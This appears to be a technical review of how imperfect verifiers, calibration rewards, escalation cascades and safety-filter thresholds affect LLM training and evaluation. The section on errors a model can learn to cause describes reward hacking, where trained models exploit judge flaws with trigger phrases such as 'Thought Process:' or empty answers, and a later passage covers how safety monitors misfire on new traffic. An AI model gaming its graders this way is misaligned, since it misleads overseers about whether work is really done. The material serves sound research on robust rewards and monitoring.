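A verifier that outputs 1 or 0 has no scale to calibrate, but its error rates still affect training. Let a be its false-alarm rate and b its miss rate. A wrong answer then has an average reward of a, and a correct one has an average reward of 1 − b. If the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a single formula covers both cases:

expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × true reward

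GRPO subtracts the group's average, which removes the constant a and leaves the true signal multiplied by 1 − a − b. This is exact if GRPO does not also divide by the standard deviation, which would add another factor.

The LLM verifier described at the beginning, with a false-alarm rate of 33.6% and a miss rate of 16.2%, has a factor of 0.50. The rule-based checker, which missed 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, has a factor of 0.90. Training with the LLM verifier can still improve a model even when most rewards go to wrong answers, because a correct answer is 2.5 times as likely as a wrong one to earn a reward. But the signal is half as strong as it would be with an error-free verifier, so the developer needs roughly four times as many answers to get the same signal-to-noise ratio.

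The factor does not include the share of correct answers. It equals one minus the normalized detection cost at β = 1, where the two error rates count equally. If a + b = 1, the verdicts carry no information, and if a + b is greater than 1, training pushes the model toward wrong answers.

Experiments partly agree with this. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which gives a factor of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong, although its factor of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. Slower learning lowers final accuracy if the training budget is fixed. With a fixed budget and a KL penalty, El Mansouri and colleagues measured losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

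The formula treats misses and false alarms as equally harmful. Rad and colleagues, whose programming experiments Gupta and Joshi also cover, compared the two at the same factor of 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were misses and 14.6 when most were false alarms, compared with 20.8 without errors. False alarms lowered the score somewhat more, but misses also lowered it substantially.

### Errors a model can learn to cause

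The formula assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of being accepted. Suppose a judge accepts any answer that opens with a certain phrase, that 1% of the model's answers do so, and that the judge makes no other mistakes. Its false-alarm rate is about 1%, so the factor is 0.99 and the judge looks excellent. But if the model solves 30% of the problems, the phrase raises an answer's expected reward from 0.3 to 1. About 8% of groups of eight will contain an answer with the phrase, and training on each of those groups will make the phrase more common. Eventually nearly every answer will open with it, and the false-alarm rate will approach 100%.

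Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues deliberately built such errors into a checker. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct checker. When it accepted every answer that began with "Certainly", accuracy stayed at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this kind of damage, because it gave the model too little advantage.

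Models also learn to exploit judge errors that nobody planted. In one case that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge tended to accept typical openings of a chain of reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

A calibration map fitted before training does not protect against this, because the harmful answers are too rare in the data used to fit it. The developer has to keep checking samples of the model's current answers against trusted labels, as Agnihotri and Kapoor could do because their training problems had an answer key.

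### What corrections achieve

If the error rates a and b are known and constant, the expected value of (observed reward − a) / (1 − a − b) is the true reward. This correction is a shift and a positive scale, so GRPO's division cancels it, as in the second row of the first table. Gupta and Joshi note that the published methods therefore apply their corrections after that step. Even then, a correction with constant rates does little more than raise the learning rate, and it amplifies the noise along with the signal.

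Corrections should help more when error rates differ between kinds of answers. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, where the checker rejected correct answers because of their format, a correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. The correction needed only the rate at which the checker rejected correct answers, which they estimated by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small second verifier. With the natural errors of real checkers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points. Even with the true error rates, the same correction failed when the reference answers were wrong in the same way as the model's answers.

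Adding a second check can be simpler and just as effective. TinyV, a small verifier that rechecks only the answers a rule-based checker rejects, added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer.

Errors that a model can exploit are harder to remove. One group retrained its judge on the strings that had fooled it, which prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge. A new search then found other strings that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Egashira and colleagues alternated between the faulty checker and a trusted one. They had to use the trusted checker at every second step to prevent collapse, and even then the model kept using the trigger.

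### Rewards that price confidence

The probability can also come from the model in training instead of the grader. A developer asks the model to state its confidence in its answer and makes the reward depend on that number. An ordinary correctness reward scores a lucky guess the same as a well-founded answer and does not penalize confident mistakes.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier score. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

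reward = c − (q − c)²

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so if an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating that probability as its confidence.

The log loss does not work in place of the Brier score. If a model's answer has a 50% chance of being correct and it reports that confidence honestly, its expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero gets 0, so the model does better to fail on purpose unless it can find an answer with at least a 65% chance of being correct. Giving correctness more weight does not fully solve this, because the expected log loss rises infinitely steeply near p = 0, so a small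 enough chance of success always earns less than no chance. Damani and colleagues prove that the approach works for bounded proper scoring rules if correctness has enough weight.

The method, called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), was used to train Qwen2.5-7B. The table compares RLCR with ordinary correctness rewards on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, and on a group of mathematics tests. Each row comes from a separate training run on that row's kind of task.

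| Training and test | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, ordinary | ECE, RLCR | Brier, ordinary | Brier, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, but the baseline was easy to beat. The ordinary model's ECE on HotpotQA equals its error rate of 37%, so its stated confidence must have been near 100% on almost every question. Always stating 62% would have given the RLCR model a Brier score of about 0.24, so most of the improvement from 0.37 to 0.21 came from learning the base rate. The rest came from distinguishing answers that were likely to be correct from those that weren't. On mathematics, a separate classifier trained to predict the ordinary model's correctness achieved a better Brier score than RLCR,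 0.15, but it required a second large model.

RLCR's advantage was clearer on unfamiliar tasks. After training on HotpotQA, its average ECE on six other datasets was 0.21, against 0.46 for the ordinary model and 0.24 for the best classifier. An error of 0.21 is still large. The reward mattered more than the prompt. When Damani and colleagues asked the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

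The stated confidence can also help choose among answers without a separate grader. Weighting each answer's vote by its confidence was more accurate than a plain majority vote. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method to confidence that the model states during its reasoning as well as at the end.

Another approach sets one explicit price. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that evaluations state a confidence target t in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering has a positive expected score when

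p > (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which simplifies to p > t

The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, which does not fit the formula.) This is again the detection cost, where a wrong answer is the false alarm and a withheld correct answer is the miss. Stating the penalty gives the model a specific operating point, whereas the Brier score rewards honest confidence across all operating points.

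Both kinds of reward depend on the verifier. A model trained with an imperfect verifier will learn to report the probability that its answer is accepted, a + (1 − a − b)p, instead of the probability p that it is correct. With the LLM verifier from earlier, the model should report a confidence of 0.34 for an answer that is certainly wrong and 0.84 for one that is certainly right. At t = 0.5, answering would increase its expected reward whenever it is at least 33% sure. At t = 0.9, it should never answer, because even an answer that is certainly right has an 84% chance of acceptance. A developer who sets high penalties therefore needs a verifier with very few errors, or must correct its verdicts first.

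### Why accuracy predicts training results poorly

Reward-model benchmarks usually report accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that training also depends on *reward variance*, which measures how spread out the scores are for answers that the model being trained is likely to write. They prove a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement under the usual training objective. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so it becomes ten times as long if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000.

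Even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can therefore train a language model slowly. To test this, Razin and colleagues took a high-quality reward model as the true reward and compressed the differences between its scores without changing their order. They put this compressed version and other reward models on a common overall scale and used each to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. The compressed version still ranked every pair correctly, but it improved the true reward more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs correctly. The training method did not divide by the group's standard deviation. Doing so would have removed at least part of the compressed version's disadvantage.

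Across the reward models, the correlation with improvement in true reward after one pass through the data was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the model's own answers. The negative correlation depends heavily on the artificial reward model, so it is weak evidence about ordinary ones. Among the five that Razin and colleagues trained normally, variance and accuracy on the model's own answers rose together, from 0.31 and 59% to 0.63 and 66%, so those results can't show which of the two mattered. An average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94, though that figure is based on only a handful of reward models.

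Accuracy on other models' answers was a worse guide to choosing a reward model. The reward model with the highest accuracy on a standard dataset (76%) had the lowest accuracy of the five on Pythia's own answers. High variance is also not enough without accuracy. In a second experiment, the public reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model, and its scores rose the most during training, but the true reward did not rise accordingly because RM-Gemma-2B was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed from one language model to another.

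The survey evidence on verifiers supports the same conclusion. Gupta and Joshi report that judges that were at most 81% accurate left a model worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Above that level, further gains in accuracy may help little. When xVerify, a trained verifier, replaced a far less accurate standard rule-based checker as the reward, the trained model improved by only 0.8 points.

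## Sending uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge or a person

A grader's owner can pay to send a case to a person or a stronger model and use that answer instead of the grader's verdict. This adds a third action, *deferral*, to accepting and rejecting.

### When a review is worth its price

As in the two-way decision, rejecting a case with target probability p has an expected cost of p × Cmiss, and accepting it costs (1 − p) × Cfa. Let r be the price of a review and e the expected cost of the reviewer's own errors on such a case. Deferring is the cheapest action when

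r + e < the smaller of p × Cmiss and (1 − p) × Cfa

Suppose either kind of error costs 5 and a perfect review costs 1. Accepting a verdict with confidence q has an expected cost of 5 × (1 − q), which is more than 1 when q is below 0.8. The owner should therefore defer every verdict with confidence below 0.8, which means every case with a target probability between 0.2 and 0.8.

Unequal costs make this band lopsided. If a miss costs 20, a false alarm 2 and a perfect review 1, the owner should defer cases with a target probability between 0.05 and 0.5. The band disappears once a review costs more than Cmiss × Cfa / (Cmiss + Cfa), which is about 1.8 in this example.

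Reviewers' errors also narrow the range of confidence levels at which a verdict should be deferred. If an error costs 5 and a review costs 1, deferring to a reviewer who is wrong on 10% of deferred cases has a total expected cost of 1.5, so the confidence threshold falls from 80% to 70%. If the reviewer is wrong on 30% of them, the threshold falls to 50% and deferral never lowers the expected cost.

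The deferral threshold depends on the reviewer's error rate on deferred cases, which tend to be hard for people too. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) collected several human opinions on pairs of chatbot answers. On average, 90% of the annotators agreed with the majority on pairs that the LLM judges had accepted, but only 81.5% did on pairs the judges had deferred. If we count disagreement with the majority as an error, a single reviewer would be wrong on 18.5% of deferred pairs, which lowers the threshold from 80% to about 61%.

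The 80% threshold comes from the costs alone, so it works only if the judge's probabilities are calibrated. Suppose a judge states 95% confidence in every verdict but is right only 70% of the time. Under the rule, no case goes to review, and the average cost is 1.5 per case, compared with 1 if every case were reviewed.

An owner with labelled cases can instead try many thresholds on them and keep the one with the lowest total cost. This only requires scores that rank verdicts well by how likely they are to be wrong, but the owner has to repeat the search when the costs or the mix of cases change.

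### Fixed and tuned thresholds on support tickets

In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, Gupta (2026) used both kinds of threshold on 47,837 support tickets in eight categories. Automatically sending a ticket cost 0 if it went to the right team and 5 if it went to the wrong one, while sending it to a person cost 1. These costs are illustrative, and Gupta assumed that the person is always right.

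Gupta tested four language models, each with and without examples in the prompt. With or without examples, every model was very overconfident and was right on at most 48% of the 1,000 tickets. GPT-4o-mini with examples gave 100% confidence for every ticket and was right on 46%. Expected calibration error ranged from 0.33 to 0.59, and isotonic regression, fitted on 500 labelled tickets for each combination of model and prompt, cut it to below 0.05.

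With the calibrated scores and the fixed 80% threshold, seven of the eight conditions deferred every ticket. The eighth, Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples, routed 19 tickets, all correctly, and cost 1.9% less than deferring everything.

Deferring every ticket made sense because the models were so inaccurate. Letting them route every ticket would have cost at least 2.6 per ticket, compared with 1 for sending it to a person. Calibration changed GPT-4o-mini's confidence from 100% on every ticket to 48% on every ticket, so even a tuned threshold could not have picked out the tickets it got right. The models had seen only category names and at most 24 examples, so the test is weak evidence of how well a carefully prompted model would do.

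Gupta used separate labelled tickets to tune the threshold for four trained classifiers, which cut costs by 36% to 38% compared with routing everything. The results for one classifier, a logistic regression on word frequencies, also show how the fixed threshold would have performed.

| Policy | Tickets routed | Accuracy on routed tickets | Cost per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route everything | 100% | 84.7% | 0.763 |
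| Tuned threshold, 0.60 | 70.5% | 95.0% | 0.472 |
| Fixed threshold, 0.80 | 48.7% | 98.2% | 0.556 |
| Defer everything | 0% | | 1 |

The fixed threshold did worse because the classifier was underconfident. Gupta's figures imply that it was right on about 85% of tickets with a stated probability between 0.6 and 0.7, and on about 73% of those between 0.5 and 0.6. Its accuracy therefore passed 80% at a stated probability of about 0.60, which is where tuning put the threshold. With a good calibration map, the fixed rule would have given nearly the same result as the tuned threshold.

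The table also shows why an error target is a poor substitute for costs. Because one error costs as much as five reviews, a ticket should be routed only if its chance of error is at most 20%. This limit applies even to the least certain ticket routed, so the average error rate over all routed tickets should be much lower. Routing everything keeps the average below 20%, at 15.3%, but costs 62% more than using the tuned threshold.

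### A cheap judge backed by a stronger one

The reviewer can also be a model. In a *cascade*, a cheap judge evaluates every case, and a stronger judge evaluates only the cases where the first judge's confidence is below a threshold. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) notes that this method requires no retraining and often does as well as more complex ones.

Li and colleagues built a cascade that sent JEV's uncertain verdicts to GPT-6, which cost about 277 times as much per judgment. JEV judged each pair of answers in both orders, and the cascade accepted its verdict if its average confidence was at least 0.9. The researchers chose this threshold on 96 labelled pairs and tested it on 1,610 others. The cascade sent 31.5% of these to GPT-6, including 85% of the pairs JEV had got wrong. It judged 93.4% of the 1,610 pairs correctly, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone,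 and cost 41% as much.

They also ran the cascade live on two new sets of pairs where JEV was weak, using 100 labelled pairs to choose a threshold for each set.

| Test pairs | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Share of GPT-6's fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| Live test, PPE (400) | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
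| Live test, JudgeBench, new answers (170) | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

The savings are more convincing than the lead over GPT-6, which comes entirely from RewardBench. A human reviewer rechecked disputed labels in a sample of 400 RewardBench pairs. In the 29 cases where GPT-6 and JEV disagreed, the reviewer sided with GPT-6 on 17 and JEV on 5, so part of the lead may come from faulty labels.

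Li and colleagues looked for the lowest threshold that kept the cascade's accuracy within two percentage points of GPT-6's, rather than using error costs to choose one. In simulations, a cascade with a threshold chosen this way fell outside that limit on new pairs 40% to 50% of the time. Requiring the lower confidence limit of the accuracy difference to stay within two points cut this to about 5% with roughly 100 labels.

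Their results still allow a rough cost calculation. In a separate analysis of 4,850 items, where JEV's confidence was below 0.9, JEV was right on 67.7% of items and GPT-6 on 75.0%. Escalating one of these items to GPT-6 cost about 1.1 cents and prevented 0.073 errors on average, so it was worthwhile if an error cost more than about 15 cents. Where JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, JEV was right on 94.7% and GPT-6 on 94.4%, so escalating all of those items would have added cost without improving accuracy.

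The cascade is weaker where JEV is confidently wrong. This was most common on RM-Bench pairs in which the wrong answer was written more elaborately. Among verdicts with at least 0.9 confidence, JEV's error rate was 7.9% on these pairs, against 1.5% when the right answer was more elaborate. With a threshold of 0.99, the cascade would have matched GPT-6's accuracy on the difficult pairs but escalated 76% of them.

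No confidence threshold helped when judges had to spot false claims in general prose without a reference text. JEV was right 53.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 56%, although both had an average confidence above 90%. JEV's confidence was unrelated to whether it was right, and GPT-5.4 would have been of little use as a second judge.

### Errors that both judges make

A second judge can correct only errors it does not share. On the 350 JudgeBench pairs that Li and colleagues used, JEV made 75 errors. GPT-6 made 15 of the same errors, so it could correct the other 60.

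The overlap was much larger when judges rated essays, dialogues and other text against rubrics. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, took JEV's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of ratings and gave those cases to three inexpensive LLM judges. These judges repeated JEV's wrong rating in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the wrong ratings almost as often.

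Cascades starting with JEV therefore added little accuracy. With the inexpensive judges as the second stage, the best cascade beat the best single judge by only 2.7 percentage points, even when Rao and Callison-Burch picked the threshold on the test data. But on seven of nine sets, a cascade matched the best LLM judge at less than half its cost.

The two studies probably got different results because their tasks differ. JudgeBench pairs have a right answer that GPT-6 can often work out by reasoning, but it can't work out how strictly a group of people graded essays that way. JEV and the LLM judges gave lower ratings than the human raters on most sets, perhaps because the rubrics left out conventions the raters had followed. Some of the shared errors may also be matters of opinion, since in the sets with several raters, the raters had disagreed on 62 of JEV's 72 confident errors.

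Escalating a verdict to a stronger judge helps less when both judges make the same errors. Suppose an error costs 5, escalation costs 0.2, and the weaker judge's verdict has a 70% chance of being right. Accepting that verdict has an expected cost of 1.5. If we assume the stronger judge is right 90% of the time, escalating has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. But if the stronger judge repeats 80% of the weaker judge's errors and keeps all its correct verdicts, it is right on only 76% of such cases, and the expected cost of escalating rises to 1.4. If it repeats 96% of the errors, the expected cost is 1.64, which is more than accepting the verdict.

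An owner should measure the second judge's accuracy on the cases the first judge would defer. Errors the first judge makes with high confidence never reach the second judge, so the owner can find them only by checking a sample of the accepted verdicts.

### Guarantees for accepted verdicts

Some owners want a guaranteed limit on the error rate among the verdicts they accept. *Conformal methods* use labelled cases to set a threshold that provides this guarantee, whatever the distribution of the scores. They usually assume *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the labelled and new cases together would not change their joint distribution. Random draws from the same traffic satisfy this.

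Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, average a judge's probabilities over both orders of a pair and accept the verdict if the result is far enough from 50%. For a target error rate α, their rule is equivalent to choosing the most permissive threshold at which

(wrong verdicts accepted + 1) / (all verdicts accepted) ≤ α

on the labelled pairs. The added 1 allows for an error on the next, unlabelled pair. With a 10% target, the threshold must accept at least 10 labelled pairs if none of the verdicts is wrong, or at least 60 if five are.

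Badshah and colleagues tested four judges on three benchmarks, using 1,000 pairs for calibration and 1,000 for testing. With a target error rate of 10%, the average error rate among accepted verdicts was between 9.7% and 9.9%. On MT-Bench, however, Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 25% of pairs and Llama-3.1-70B accepted 54%.

Poor ranking explains most of those deferrals. According to *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), a judge whose overall error rate μ is above the target α must defer at least (μ − α) / (1 − α) of its cases, and it reaches this minimum if it defers only its errors. Qwen2.5-7B was wrong on 26% of the MT-Bench pairs, so with perfect ranking it would have needed to defer only 18% of them instead of 75%.

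The error rates are also averages over 1,000 random splits of the data, while an owner calibrates only once. The averages are so close to the 10% target that many individual splits probably exceeded it.

The theorem in *SCOPE* also states a stronger guarantee than exchangeability supports. Suppose a judge is wrong on 15% of pairs and its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. The verdicts accepted on new pairs then have a 15% error rate at any threshold. But in about one calibration set in five, the ten most confident verdicts will all be right by chance (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20). The rule then accepts some verdicts, and their true error rate is 15% instead of the guaranteed 10%. The method worked in the experiments because the judges' confidence was informative and the calibration sets were large.

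Jung and colleagues use a method that guarantees, with at least 90% probability over the choice of calibration set, that the true error rate is within the target. They start with the strictest threshold and relax it step by step as long as an upper confidence limit on the error rate stays below the target. For a 10% target, this requires at least 22 accepted pairs with no errors, or 38 with one.

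They applied this to a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that judged which of two summaries was better, with a target of 90% agreement with people. The cascade accepted 56% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits. GPT-4 with a threshold tuned without the safety margin accepted 58% but met the target in only 48% of splits.

The cascade's savings depend on how it measures confidence. Jung and colleagues prompted each judge with examples from up to five different annotators and averaged the resulting probabilities. On chatbot answers, the version with five annotators cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. Using one annotator instead lowered the cost to 0.66 times that of GPT-4 and reduced the share of pairs accepted only from 63% to 61%.

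Both guarantees can fail when the cases change, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose a judge's accepted verdicts are wrong 5% of the time on chat and 30% of the time on code. If 80% of the accepted verdicts concern chat and 20% concern code, the overall error rate is 10%. If they are split evenly, it is 17.5%.

How well a threshold works on new data depends on how the data has changed. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from others, and it still met its target more than 90% of the time. But in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, which covers tasks such as extracting data from text, thresholds set on one dataset and applied to another missed their targets in 14 of 16 cases. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) suggests monitoring drift and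 recalibrating when it becomes too large. Recalibrating takes little computation but requires new labels.

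## Setting thresholds for safety decisions

Nearly all messages that reach a safety filter are harmless, and the filter usually has to decide without waiting for a reviewer. Its threshold should reflect how rare harm is and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

### A threshold for rare harm

Suppose that one message in 1,000 is harmful, and that the filter's owner considers passing one harmful message as bad as blocking 100 harmless ones. The Bayes threshold is then

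ln β = ln((1/100) × (0.999/0.001)) = ln 9.99 ≈ 2.30

The filter should block a message if its score is at least ten times as likely for a harmful message as for a harmless one.

An owner with calibrated probabilities can compare expected costs directly. If a message has probability p of being harmful, the expected cost is 100 × p for passing it and 1 − p for blocking it. Blocking has the lower expected cost when p exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. This agrees with the log-likelihood ratio threshold of 2.30, which raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to about 1%.

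The owner will therefore block some messages that are 99% likely to be harmless. Anyone who finds that unacceptable thinks a miss is less bad than 100 false alarms.

The 1% cutoff works only for probabilities based on the real share of harmful messages. A grader calibrated on a test set that is half harmful would give a message at that cutoff a probability of 91% instead of 1%, so applying the 1% cutoff to its scores would block far too many messages. On a grader calibrated to live traffic, the usual 50% cutoff would block too few. It corresponds to a log-likelihood ratio of 6.9, which is right only if blocking a harmless message is as bad as allowing a harmful one.

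With these error costs, the normalized cost is Pmiss + 9.99 × Pfa. A filter that catches 80% of harmful messages and blocks 1% of harmless ones has a normalized cost of 0.30, compared with 1.0 for no filter. If the same filter blocked more than 8% of harmless messages, it would be better to have no filter.

### Error direction and calibration in Safety-Flag

Hu's Safety-Flag benchmark shows how far current graders are from such a threshold. It uses about 200 items from each of seven datasets. BeaverTails covers many kinds of harm, XSTest has harmless prompts that look dangerous, Ethics describes moral and immoral acts, and WildGuard includes prompts written to get past safeguards. Aegis, ToxiChat and ToxiGen cover unsafe requests, offensive dialogue and hostility toward social groups. About half the items in each dataset are harmful, so a model cannot score well by flagging everything.

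Each dataset keeps its own definition of harm. As a check, two LLM judges relabelled 150 items without seeing the original labels. Their agreement with those labels (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.89 and 0.87 overall, but 0.68 and 0.61 on Aegis.

Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of benign items, and OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful ones. These opposite biases persisted when Hu changed the random seed or left out any one dataset. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in the prompt had a larger effect, reversing the direction of the errors in 4 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. On Ethics, OLMo went from missing 80% of harmful items to flagging 73% of benign ones. Some of a grader's apparent leniency or strictness is therefore a bias toward one letter.

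Among the five models in the main ranking, OLMo had the lowest expected calibration error (0.127), so anyone choosing a filter by that measure would have picked it. But it also had the highest miss rate, letting through more than half of the harmful content. Its calibration error implies an average confidence of about 80%, not very far above its accuracy of 68%. Gemma-2-9B was right on 83% of items, but its average confidence must have been close to 100%.

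Hu then applied temperature scaling, which cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It changed no verdicts because Hu's cutoff was 50%, and temperature scaling never moves a score across 50%. At a cutoff of 2.3, scaling does change decisions. Gemma's fitted temperature was 6.2, so its raw log-odds would have to reach about 14, a token probability of roughly 0.999999, to justify blocking. If the owner applied the 2.3 cutoff to the raw log-odds, the filter would block messages whose scores were only about 1.4 times as likely for harmful content as for harmless content.

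This calculation assumes that the model isn't biased toward either answer. Llama clearly is, and its calibration error was still 0.118 after scaling. Llama needs a calibration map with an offset, such as Platt scaling.

Safety-Flag also provides evidence on the earlier disagreement about token probability. In Hu's main test, the models gave a label without reasoning first. Token probability ranked errors better than stated confidence for all six open models, although stated confidence was better calibrated. The ranking result fits the explanation that token probability works best without written reasoning.

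### Comparing the graders with no filter

Hu's cost formula is the unnormalized detection cost with the price of a false alarm set to 1:

cost = (1 − π) × Pfa + π × λ × Pmiss

Here λ is the number of false alarms that count as much as one miss. Hu uses the formula to find which of the six open models has the lowest loss at different values of π and λ, and recommends OLMo when at most 5% of content is harmful. But Hu doesn't compare the models with flagging nothing, which has a loss of π × λ.

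The table applies the formula to Hu's published error rates, with 1% harmful content and λ = 10. NIST used the same two values from 1997 to 2008, and they again give a threshold of about 2.3. The last column shows how heavily a miss must be weighted before the grader does better than flagging nothing.

| Grader | False alarms | Misses | Cost | Lowest worthwhile λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.7% | 24.9% | 0.081 | 7.5 |
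| Flag nothing | 0% | 100% | 0.100 | |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% | 0.115 | 12 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.151 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.176 | 20 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.5% | 20.8% | 0.184 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.193 | 20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.277 | 29 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.409 | 44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.847 | 91 |

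Only gpt-4.1-mini is better than no filter. OLMo is not the best choice at any prior or error cost. It beats Qwen2.5-32B only when β is above about 5.2, but flagging nothing is already better than OLMo once β exceeds about 4.7. The gap between these limits is small enough that it could be due to sampling error, but even without the gap, OLMo would be the best choice only in a narrow range of β.

These costs apply to each model's default cutoff. A stricter cutoff would reduce false alarms and could change the graders' ranking. With good calibration, no grader would do worse than flagging nothing. Live traffic contains many messages that are more obviously harmless than the benchmark's. If OLMo's false-alarm rate were half as high on live traffic, its cost would fall to about 0.103.

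### Dedicated guard models

Developers also train *guard models* specifically to detect unsafe text. Hu tested four on all the datasets except Ethics, because they aren't designed to make moral judgments. With the error weights in the table, Llama Guard 3 has a cost of 0.082, ShieldGemma 0.088, WildGuard 0.141 and Aegis 0.202. ShieldGemma misses half of the harmful content but still has a lower cost than flagging nothing, because it flags only 3.8% of benign items.

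The guards were also better calibrated. On datasets that did not overlap with their training data, their average calibration error was 0.13, against 0.205 for the general-purpose models.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built a guard whose score has the form of a log-likelihood ratio. LLaDA-Guard uses a language model that fills in hidden words. It hides parts of a message and measures how well the model restores them when the message carries the label "unsafe" and when it carries the label "safe":

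score = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

The guard flags a message if its score is above zero, which is the right threshold when harmful and harmless messages are equally common and both kinds of error are equally serious. Lek and colleagues note that the real share of harmful messages is often unknown. An owner who can estimate that share could replace zero with ln β, provided the scores are accurate that far up the scale.

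LLaDA-Guard had an average calibration error of 0.0875, against 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, although Qwen3Guard ranked messages slightly better. Lek and colleagues also counted wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence. This check is useful here because a log-likelihood ratio of 2.3 corresponds to a probability of 91% at even prior odds. LLaDA-Guard made fewer of these errors than the other leading guards, but it flagged 12% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito". WildGuard flagged 23% of them and Llama Guard 3 flagged 5%. With β near 10, a filter with a 12% false-alarm rate on all traffic would be worse than no filter, even if it caught every harmful message.

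### False-alarm budgets on new traffic

Speaker-recognition researchers object that a fixed false-alarm rate, or *false-alarm budget*, implies costs without stating them. A more immediate problem is that a threshold chosen to meet the budget on one collection of harmless chats may produce too many false alarms on other traffic.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) set the thresholds of several monitors to flag 1% of harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. With β near 10, an increase from 1% to 3.6% counts as much as missing another 26% of harmful messages.

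The flag rate can also fall on different traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two of the systems had thresholds that flagged 0.1% of WildChat. On Anthropic's own traffic, one flagged 0.073% and the other 0.038%.

Message length can cause a much larger shift. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) tested probes that read the model's internal activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One probe flagged 1.1% of short harmless coding prompts but 82% of harmless prompts that were close to a million tokens long. It scored a prompt by its most suspicious tokens, so a long prompt gave it many more chances of a high score. Other designs avoided this problem. The one the researchers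 selected for further tests flagged 0.7% of the short prompts and 1.2% of the long ones.

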